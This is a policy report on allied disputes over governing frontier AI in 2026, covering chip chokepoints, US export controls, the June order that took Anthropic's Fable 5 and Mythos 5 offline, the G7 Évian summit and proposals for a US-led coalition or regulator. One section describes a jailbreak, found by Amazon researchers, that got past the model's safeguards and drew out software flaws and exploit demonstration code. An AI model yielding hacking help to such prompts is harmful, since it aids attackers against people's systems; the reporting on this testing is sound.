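# How democratic allies disagree over governing advanced AI: a US-led coalition, shared international standards, or European technological sovereignty

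## Who makes advanced AI and how governments can control access to it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. In 2026 the strongest come from a few American companies, and people in Europe, Canada, Japan and elsewhere mostly use them over the internet. Democratic governments agree that they should cooperate on the safety and security of these models, but they disagree about which government should lead, who should have access to the strongest models and chips, who should test the models, and how much of the technology a country should control itself.

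Much of the disagreement comes from geography. No country builds a frontier model entirely by itself, because the work takes several steps, each with only a handful of suppliers. A government with authority over one of those suppliers can cut off other countries' access to that supplier's products. How much this hurts them, and how soon, depends on the step.

### From chip design to applications

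A company trains a model by running a very large calculation over text, images and other data. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the company's involvement. Training and running a model both require compute, or processing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres.

American companies design most of those chips. The four leading American designers are Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a data project that estimates how much of the world's chip-making capacity they use. The United States can refuse supply at this step through export controls, which require a government licence before a technology goes to certain countries, companies or people. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of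 the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and grants or denies the licences. One rule requires a licence to sell advanced computing chips to companies with headquarters in China. BIS confirmed at the end of May that the rule applies even when the Chinese company's operation is in another country, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia* (Tolomia, 2026).

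Chips that a customer has already installed keep working. Nvidia denies in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that its processors can be disabled remotely. The company has a commercial reason to say so, but American lawmakers assume the same. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would make companies verify where their chips are, but it would give nobody the power to turn off a chip that smugglers had diverted, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who co-sponsors the act, plans a stricter bill for next year that would require each advanced processor to check its licence before going online. If Congress passed that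 bill, owning the hardware would protect a foreign buyer much less than it does now.

A customer who is refused today loses access to the next generation of chips. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 141 on the older H200. A data centre that cannot buy the newer chip falls behind its competitors even though its existing equipment still works.

Chip factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The most precise ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. ASML's *Our products* describes the technology as unique to the company, and *Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML* (2026), a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, confirms that no one else makes it. ASML also sells older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which factories still use for advanced chips.

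The Dutch government can therefore refuse supply. It has required licences for certain DUV machines since September 2023, and a year later it extended the requirement to more types. Officials decide case by case, and the rule applies to every destination outside the EU, according to Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). Washington also has influence, and RUSI notes that the Dutch restrictions came after years of American pressure. Until the 2024 change, ASML applied to the American government for permission to ship two of its DUV models, and it now applies to the Dutch government instead, according to its *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

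A chip factory that loses its equipment supplier can keep using the machines it has, and almost every lithography system ASML has shipped is still running. But the machines need maintenance. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) estimates that without ASML's engineers, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. ASML is the best-known of several chokepoints at this stage. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* argues that the United States and its partners control many lesser-known inputs to advanced chips.

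The chips are made mostly in Taiwan. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the processors for the American designers and packages them with memory chips from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, puts Taiwan's share of the world's foundry market, the business of making chips to other companies' designs, at more than 78 percent. Tung represents Taiwan in Singapore and has an interest in making the island look indispensable, but American figures are consistent with a high Taiwanese share. The United States makes fewer than one in eight of the world's chips, according to *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), a study by ITIF, a Washington think tank. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the American share of fabrication fell from 37 percent in 1990 to less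 than 10 percent.

Taiwan or South Korea could stop the supply of new AI chips to every country, including the United States. Both rely on American military support, so it is hard to imagine either deliberately refusing to supply the United States. Scarcity is the more immediate problem for other countries. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) in the second half of 2025, and that they take 80 to 85 percent of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging. It expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. A European company with a good chip design of its own would have to compete for the remaining memory and packaging capacity.

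Most organisations rent computing power instead of buying these chips. They rent it from cloud providers, companies that own data centres and sell the use of them over the internet. Three American companies provide about 70 percent of Europe's cloud infrastructure, according to *Get over your X*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Even a data centre in Frankfurt or Dublin can have an American owner, who must obey American orders. The paper gives the example of the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after Washington imposed sanctions. When a provider closes an account, the customer immediately loses the service and any stored data that isn't copied elsewhere. The Commerce Department has also begun to regulate the renting of chips. In late November 2026 Nvidia was putting into effect new department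 rules on remote access to chips anywhere in the world, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

Three companies stand out among the makers of frontier models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and works largely in Britain, though its owner is American. All three keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control and sell access to the models. Customers send requests and receive answers, so they cannot use a model if the company cuts off access. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to abruptly disable both models for every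 customer as a result.

The best-known European developer is Mistral, a Paris company in which ASML invested €1.3 billion in 2025 for a share of about 11 percent, according to ASML's *Strategic report*. Mistral has released many of its models as open-weight, so anyone can download the weights and Mistral cannot withdraw them afterward. For example, someone who saved Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, can still run it on their own computer, whatever Mistral or the French government decides. They could still lose access to later versions, and larger open-weight models require a supply of chips.

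Lovable, a Swedish application company valued by investors at $6.6 billion, lets people build a website or an app by describing it in a chat. According to Kaltheuner and Saari's *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* (2026), Lovable sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google. Sweden could in theory restrict what Lovable sells abroad, but its customers could probably find a substitute easily. Lovable is more exposed, because if it lost the American models it would have to switch to others, and its product could suddenly get worse. Its suppliers could threaten its business as well as governments. Kaltheuner and Saari cite images from April 2026 that appear to show Anthropic building an app maker that would compete directly with Lovable.

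### Licences, conditions and common standards

The United States has the widest set of tools for controlling access, partly because its export rules apply well beyond its borders. ECFR notes that a foreign manufacturer can be subject to them if its goods contain American technology or components. This gives Washington some control over the Dutch and Taiwanese steps in production as well as its own.

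The rules also apply inside the United States. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export to that person's country of nationality. This is called a deemed export. Under the test in BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, for example, a laboratory in California needs a licence to show a French engineer on a work visa the plans for a controlled chip-making tool if it would need one to send the same plans to France. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists the exceptions, which include permanent residents, people with protected status and the ordinary published results of fundamental research. The rule matters for AI companies because they employ many researchers from abroad.

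BIS sometimes acts without publishing a rule. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has done this fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), which describes the 2018 act as the most likely basis for the June order. Because the letters are confidential, an allied government may learn of a restriction only when its companies lose a supplier.

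Developers and governments can also choose structured access, which falls between a ban and open release. Approved users work with a model under conditions but don't receive its weights. For instance, a company might let a bank's security team use a powerful model to look for flaws in the bank's own software, while logging every request and keeping the right to end the arrangement. The supplier can withdraw one user's access without affecting the others. But users still depend on a remote service that the supplier or its government can end.

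Under any such arrangement, governments need to know how dangerous a given model is, and several have set up AI security institutes to find out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which also issues export licences. Officials from both countries can examine the same model, as when Anthropic worked with the US government and AISI on attempts to break the safeguards of Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. The launch came only days before the June order, so helping to test a model did not guarantee a foreign institute's country continued access to it.

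Testers in different countries need some agreement on methods to rely on each other's results. A technical standard is a written specification, agreed in advance, for how to make, measure or test something. The USB-C standard, for example, lets one company's charger fit another company's phone. A standard for frontier models might specify which tests show whether a model gives real help to someone planning a cyberattack, and what score should count as a warning. Governments can write standards among themselves or use a multi-stakeholder process that includes governments, companies, researchers and civil society. For example, at ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, businesses, engineers and user groups help shape policies, and governments advise.

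In the European Union, much of this work falls to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which proposes laws and enforces the AI Act's rules for makers of general-purpose models. But the Dutch government issues the licences that determine who may buy ASML's machines, which give Europe its strongest position in the supply chain. The Commission and the Dutch government may not want the same things.

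The allies discuss these issues in the G7, a group of wealthy democracies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) whose leaders meet every year. The EU also takes part. G7 declarations carry political weight but are not legally binding.

### Three positions

At the G7 summit in Évian-les-Bains, France, in June 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies joined President Trump, President Macron and others for a closed lunch. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argued there for a US-led coalition in which democracies would coordinate AI rules, model access and chip trade. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for a standing international forum of governments and experts that would agree testing standards and assess risks. Supporters of European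 technological sovereignty, including ECFR, want Europe to be able to obtain, run and change key technologies without another power being able to cut off its access.

People do not fit neatly into these camps. Altman told the leaders that OpenAI is an American company and "will be governed by the laws of the United States", according to Axios' *New global order* (2026). Macron, whose country is home to Mistral, urged the wealthy democracies at the summit to regulate advanced AI together, Newsday (2026) reported. ECFR asks Europe to have "just enough" capability in chips, cloud computing, AI and space to escape its most dangerous dependencies, rather than rebuild the whole supply chain.

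The three positions part on four questions:

- **Chips:** which chips and model weights should the United States be able to withhold from its own allies?
- **Testing:** who tests the strongest models, and which governments accept the results?
- **Dependence:** how much reliance on American suppliers can Europe live with, and how much of it could Europe realistically shed?
- **Common rules:** should Washington run them, or a body in which other governments have an equal say?

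## The American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign users

On 12 June 2026 the United States used export controls against a particular frontier model. This was the first known case of its kind, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. All customers of Anthropic's two strongest models, including Americans, lost access, and the controls stayed in force for 18 days. President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for reviewing such models ten days before the controls began.

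### The executive order of 2 June

The White House published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Most of it deals with defending American computer systems. For instance, Trump told the Treasury to work with industry to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws and distribute fixes.

In a section on frontier models, Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A company that joins can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else. It then works with officials to choose "trusted partners" who receive the model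 early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. The order does not mention cutting off foreign users, and it does not specify whether a trusted partner can be foreign.

Trump's order also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing of new models. It does not ban licensing, however, and a later clause preserves the powers that other laws already give to government departments. The Commerce Department had long held wide powers over exports, so it could demand a licence from Anthropic without breaking Trump's order.

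### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved its release. Dawn published the Reuters report as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

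At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Spencer Fane.

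Most export controls begin with a published rule that binds every company selling a type of product. Lutnick used a quicker tool, a private "is informed" letter, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The letter binds only the company that receives it, so competitors can keep selling similar products.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to sign off on such letters. The State Department, which deals with allied governments, therefore had no formal say in an order that cut off all of them.

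Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first provision, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

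Lutnick gave that risk as his reason. He did not explain what those services would do with the models, and Bloomberg's reporters, who also saw the letter, concluded that he had offered no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The provision is also an odd basis for a worldwide licence requirement, since it concerns a short list of hostile countries and the letter required a licence for a British hospital as well as a Russian spy agency.

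### The dispute over the jailbreak

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, or a way around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Their prompts led the model to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave an attacker nothing new. When it ran the same tasks on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, withholding Fable 5 could hardly have kept this ability from Chinese intelligence. Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an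 open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

The comparison with weaker models only partly answers the government's concern. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model, and only the safeguards separate it from Fable 5. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. An official could therefore accept all the company's test results and still doubt that the safeguards would hold. The company says it monitors for such attacks and can stop them quickly. It also argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow jailbreak were enough to justify a recall.

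Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). At the House hearing, Kessler denied that a phone call had prompted the letter and said it was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks.

Anthropic and the American government were already on bad terms. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Foreign governments therefore could not easily tell how much of the June order was motivated by security concerns.

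### Foreign staff and American customers

Anthropic could no longer let many of its own employees use the models, because the letter covered deemed exports and so applied to foreign staff inside the United States. The deemed-export rule usually affects people differently by nationality, because a product may need a licence for China and none for France. Lutnick required a licence for every destination, so Anthropic needed one for a French or Canadian researcher on a work visa in San Francisco, just as it did for a Chinese one.

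The legal case is strongest for employees like these. Some of them work directly with the model's weights, and the Harvard Law Review essay argues that giving a foreign national access to weights probably counts as releasing technology. Customers, by contrast, receive only the model's answers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown points out that those opinions are still on the BIS website. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, but Lutnick assumed in his letter that BIS already had it.

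The government's best reply may be that access to a model's answers amounts to slow access to the technology, because someone can put a huge number of questions to the model and train another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this, which is called distillation. The Harvard essay finds the argument weak because BIS does not treat every chance of copying as a release. For example, American rules let a foreign national in the United States receive the compiled version of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code.

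Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, raised these questions in a lawsuit on 23 June. The department withdrew the controls a week later.

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, not just foreigners, because the requirement took effect at once, the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and it faced criminal penalties for mistakes. A billing address in Ohio does not show whether the customer is an American citizen. Many people also reach the models through other companies' products. If an American firm built Fable 5 into a programming tool and an Indian engineer in its Texas office used it, Anthropic would see only requests from the firm. Greenberg Traurig warned clients that they might need to check their internal tools and automated agents for such connections. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

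### The lunch at Évian

The G7 summit opened three days after the letter. Allied countries had lost access to Mythos, which Anthropic had already given to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including hospitals, power companies and water suppliers. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with the Americans, mainly with Lutnick, diplomats told Reuters (*G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*, The Straits Times).

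The diplomats discussed a trusted partners scheme, under which approved countries or companies could use restricted American models to build stronger cyber defences. In Trump's executive order, the same phrase means recipients whom a developer and American officials choose together. The diplomats wanted a guaranteed place for allies.

The working lunch on 17 June had the theme of "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". The leaders' guests included Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, the Associated Press reported in WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). The heads of smaller companies also came: Mistral (France), Cohere (Canada), Black Forest Labs (Germany), Domyn (Italy), Sakana AI (Japan) and Synthesia (Britain). The founders and chief executives of several AI companies had never before joined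 a working session with G7 leaders, according to Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*. Bitter, of the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, takes the guest list as a sign that the other members do not want to depend on the United States.

Access to the blocked models was an underlying concern as Amodei, Hassabis and Altman made their cases for a coalition and a forum. Macron urged Washington to share its most advanced AI. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was gentler, praising American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly and arguing that European use of the best models served both sides, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, said afterwards that there had been a number of proposals and that "the consensus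 was we need something".

The leaders did not agree on what that something should be. They adopted nine statements at the summit, on subjects from Ukraine to cancer, but none was mainly about frontier AI. In a passage of the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), they asked finance ministers and central bankers to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, and the G7's cybersecurity experts to share more information "as appropriate". The passage is not binding and does not mention access to American models.

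Macron described a more ambitious plan at his closing press conference (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, 2026). He said the leaders had agreed to work on a platform through which democracies would set common standards for frontier models and share what they learn about security. Ministers were to finalise the work in September.

### How the controls ended

Anthropic's engineers meanwhile met American officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any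 time.

The second letter did not extend access to allied governments. A South Korean engineer at a listed American company could now use Mythos 5, but the South Korean government could not. Semafor also reported that American officials had worried about an earlier Mythos partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. Washington might therefore distrust a company from an allied country even if it trusted that country's government.

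Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable to everyone until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

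Anthropic's own list of commitments is longer. The company promised to give American officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks more harmless programming requests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would take account of how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, which was the basis of Anthropic's defence. Neither governments nor companies had an agreed measure of this kind in June.

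Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for the approved American organisations, and Anthropic was still working with the government to extend it to its other partners at home and abroad. The formal controls had ended, but the foreign partners still had no access. They had no licence to apply for and were waiting for Anthropic and American officials to reach an understanding.

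### GPT-5.6 and the private framework

OpenAI accepted similar limits without an export order. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the government had requested the limited release. The company objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, defenders and "global partners". Two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology, had raised the national security concerns. Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, according to The Information, as cited in TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

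CAISI, the American testing body, then examined the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July. Altman said it had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

A White House official denied that the government had approved anything, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and citing the executive order of 2 June (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The law required no permission, but OpenAI received the request two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic's models offline. Kessler acknowledged this pressure at the July hearing, when he said that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside the voluntary process.

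The administration completed the framework for that process by early August and decided not to publish it. Only the participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the public does not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quoted a post by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Secrecy has an obvious use for hacking tests, since a published test could help a developer or an attacker prepare for it. The reason for keeping the list of eligible countries secret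 is less clear.

The trusted partners scheme from Évian made little visible progress over the same weeks. Macron had predicted on 17 June that access would widen in the "coming weeks", according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. In mid-July Bitter still described the scheme only as a reported initiative, and public reporting into early August contained no announcement that the G7 or the United States had adopted it. When the American framework was ready, it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. When Axios asked about it, the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not reply.

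## The case for a coalition of democracies led by the United States

At the Évian lunch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the G7 leaders to accept American leadership on AI. Five days earlier, the American government had forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind joined Amodei in making the case and wanted an American-led body to set technical standards.

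Amodei named three areas for cooperation, The Next Web reported, citing a person familiar with the talks. Democracies would arrange structured access to frontier models, trade chips and critical components among themselves but not with China, and work together against the use of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and hostile intelligence work. He urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", Axios reported, and Hassabis asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that cooperates closely with other democracies.

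Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition, according to The Next Web's sources. Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, said the other leaders acknowledged that Washington could play the main role in setting standards. OpenAI would benefit from that outcome, and leaders who accept that the United States could lead a coalition have not committed their countries to joining it.

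### The argument step by step

The argument starts from Amodei's forecast that AI will become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each able to work on its own task. A government with 100 million such workers could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing and weapons research. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June order, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

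If AI turns out like the internet, which made many countries richer without giving any of them control over the others, the rest of the argument becomes much less urgent. In early 2025, Amodei put his confidence in his forecast at 70 or 80 percent, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He now points to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos models as proof that AI already matters to national security.

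The next step in the argument is that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* gives the fullest account of why. A government with powerful AI could read all of a country's electronic messages and list everyone who disagrees with it. It could also command drones, which would never refuse an order as soldiers sometimes do. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He also thinks a lead in AI could keep growing, since each generation of AI can help design the next.

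Amodei argues that democracies can prevent this because they control the supply of chips. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's 2026 policy paper on competition with China cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will reach only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity this year and 2 percent next year. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to chips and chip-making tools the most significant factor the United States can control.

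No democracy controls all of that supply, as the writer Sebastian Mallaby pointed out at the Council on Foreign Relations, so a split among them would waste their advantage. If the Netherlands sold China the machines that Washington wanted to withhold, an American ban on chips would achieve much less.

People with no AI model to sell have also argued for a coalition. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded that no single democracy can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, but that a group could pool land, power generation, capital and suppliers. In its financial model of data centres, most of the money goes on computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere, and a one-year delay costs an American facility more than a doubling of its electricity price. A smaller ally with expensive power could therefore still be a good place to build if it connected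 new data centres to the grid quickly.

The final part of the argument is that the United States should lead. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July, Hassabis argues that the country's "economic and technical standing" puts it in a good position to take the first step. The strongest companies are also mostly American, so the United States can regulate them directly.

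The earlier steps in the argument support US leadership less than they seem to. They show that democracies need each other, and the Dutch and Taiwanese chokepoints are reasons to give the Netherlands and Taiwan a large say. Amodei himself doesn't name a leader in the June essay and describes a coalition of states that each have full authority over their own affairs.

### Amodei's coalition from 2024 to 2026

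Amodei first proposed the coalition in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente", or loose alliance. Democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips. They would use their lead to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer a share in the benefits of AI to any country that supported the coalition (the "carrot").

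Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. He argued that as more of the world joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better by giving up the contest and accepting the same offer. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had no serious rival.

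Three months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper Chinese model was roughly to be expected. He argued that as costs fall, companies spend the same money or more on smarter models, so whoever has more chips still ends up ahead.

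He expected AI that surpasses nearly all humans at nearly everything to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China obtained those chips, he argued, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by directing more of its talent and industry to military uses. If it didn't, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, and only the United States and its allies would have such models. He thought smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips but were unlikely to move millions.

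That essay puts America's allies on the winning side but doesn't cover what they would get. At the Council on Foreign Relations that spring, Amodei backed a more specific answer, the Biden administration's diffusion rule. The rule sorted countries into three tiers of access to American chips, with most but not all of the developed world in the top tier. Washington alone decided each country's tier. The Trump administration soon abandoned the rule.

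By January 2026 Amodei had become more wary of the coalition's own members. *The Adolescence of Technology* ranks the governments and companies that might abuse AI, and places democracies that are strong in AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party. He ranks them so high because a handful of officials could operate tools that used to require the cooperation of thousands. The list also includes AI companies, including his own. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

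The June essay turns these ideas into terms of membership. Members would share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would adopt compatible safety rules, use AI to help defend each other, and spread its benefits faster, for example by aligning how they approve new medicines. Each would also have to renounce AI-powered repression at home. Ideologically aligned democracies would join first, and other countries could follow if they met the standards.

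For an ally, the main gap in this list is access to the models. Amodei promises members chips, but not access to Claude or its competitors. He raised structured access at Évian a week later, after the June order had shown how much access mattered.

### Two designs for an American regulator

A coalition with common safety rules needs somebody to write and apply them. Amodei's example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American agency that must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. He wants independent testers to check every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release.

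Amodei would let officials use this power only against those four dangers, and the law would have to guard against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He expects to ask for tougher measures if models come to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

Hassabis prefers a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency and is paid for by the American securities industry. His version would have independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board, and would get most of its money from AI companies. It would choose a set of tests, and any model that scored highly enough would count as a frontier model.

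Companies would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The rule could cover open and closed models from any country, but would exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

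The two plans differ mainly in who makes the final decision, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Amodei would give it to government from the start. Hassabis would start with an industry body and strengthen its rules later. Both want the United States to set the terms, and Axios found the same preference in Altman's plan for an international forum.

Hassabis's proposed body would first work with American agencies and national laboratories, and he hopes the result would then lead other countries to a consensus. He briefed European officials before publishing, but his essay doesn't reserve a board seat for any foreign government. He wanted the body running before the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

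Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and even Elon Musk praised the plan. In mid-September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### What the Trump administration has done

The administration also talks about an AI alliance, but it has treated it mostly as a matter of trade. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for exporting the full range of American AI products, from chips and cloud services to models and applications, so that friendly countries would not buy Chinese ones instead. It also called on allies to match American export controls and proposed trade pressure on those that undercut them.

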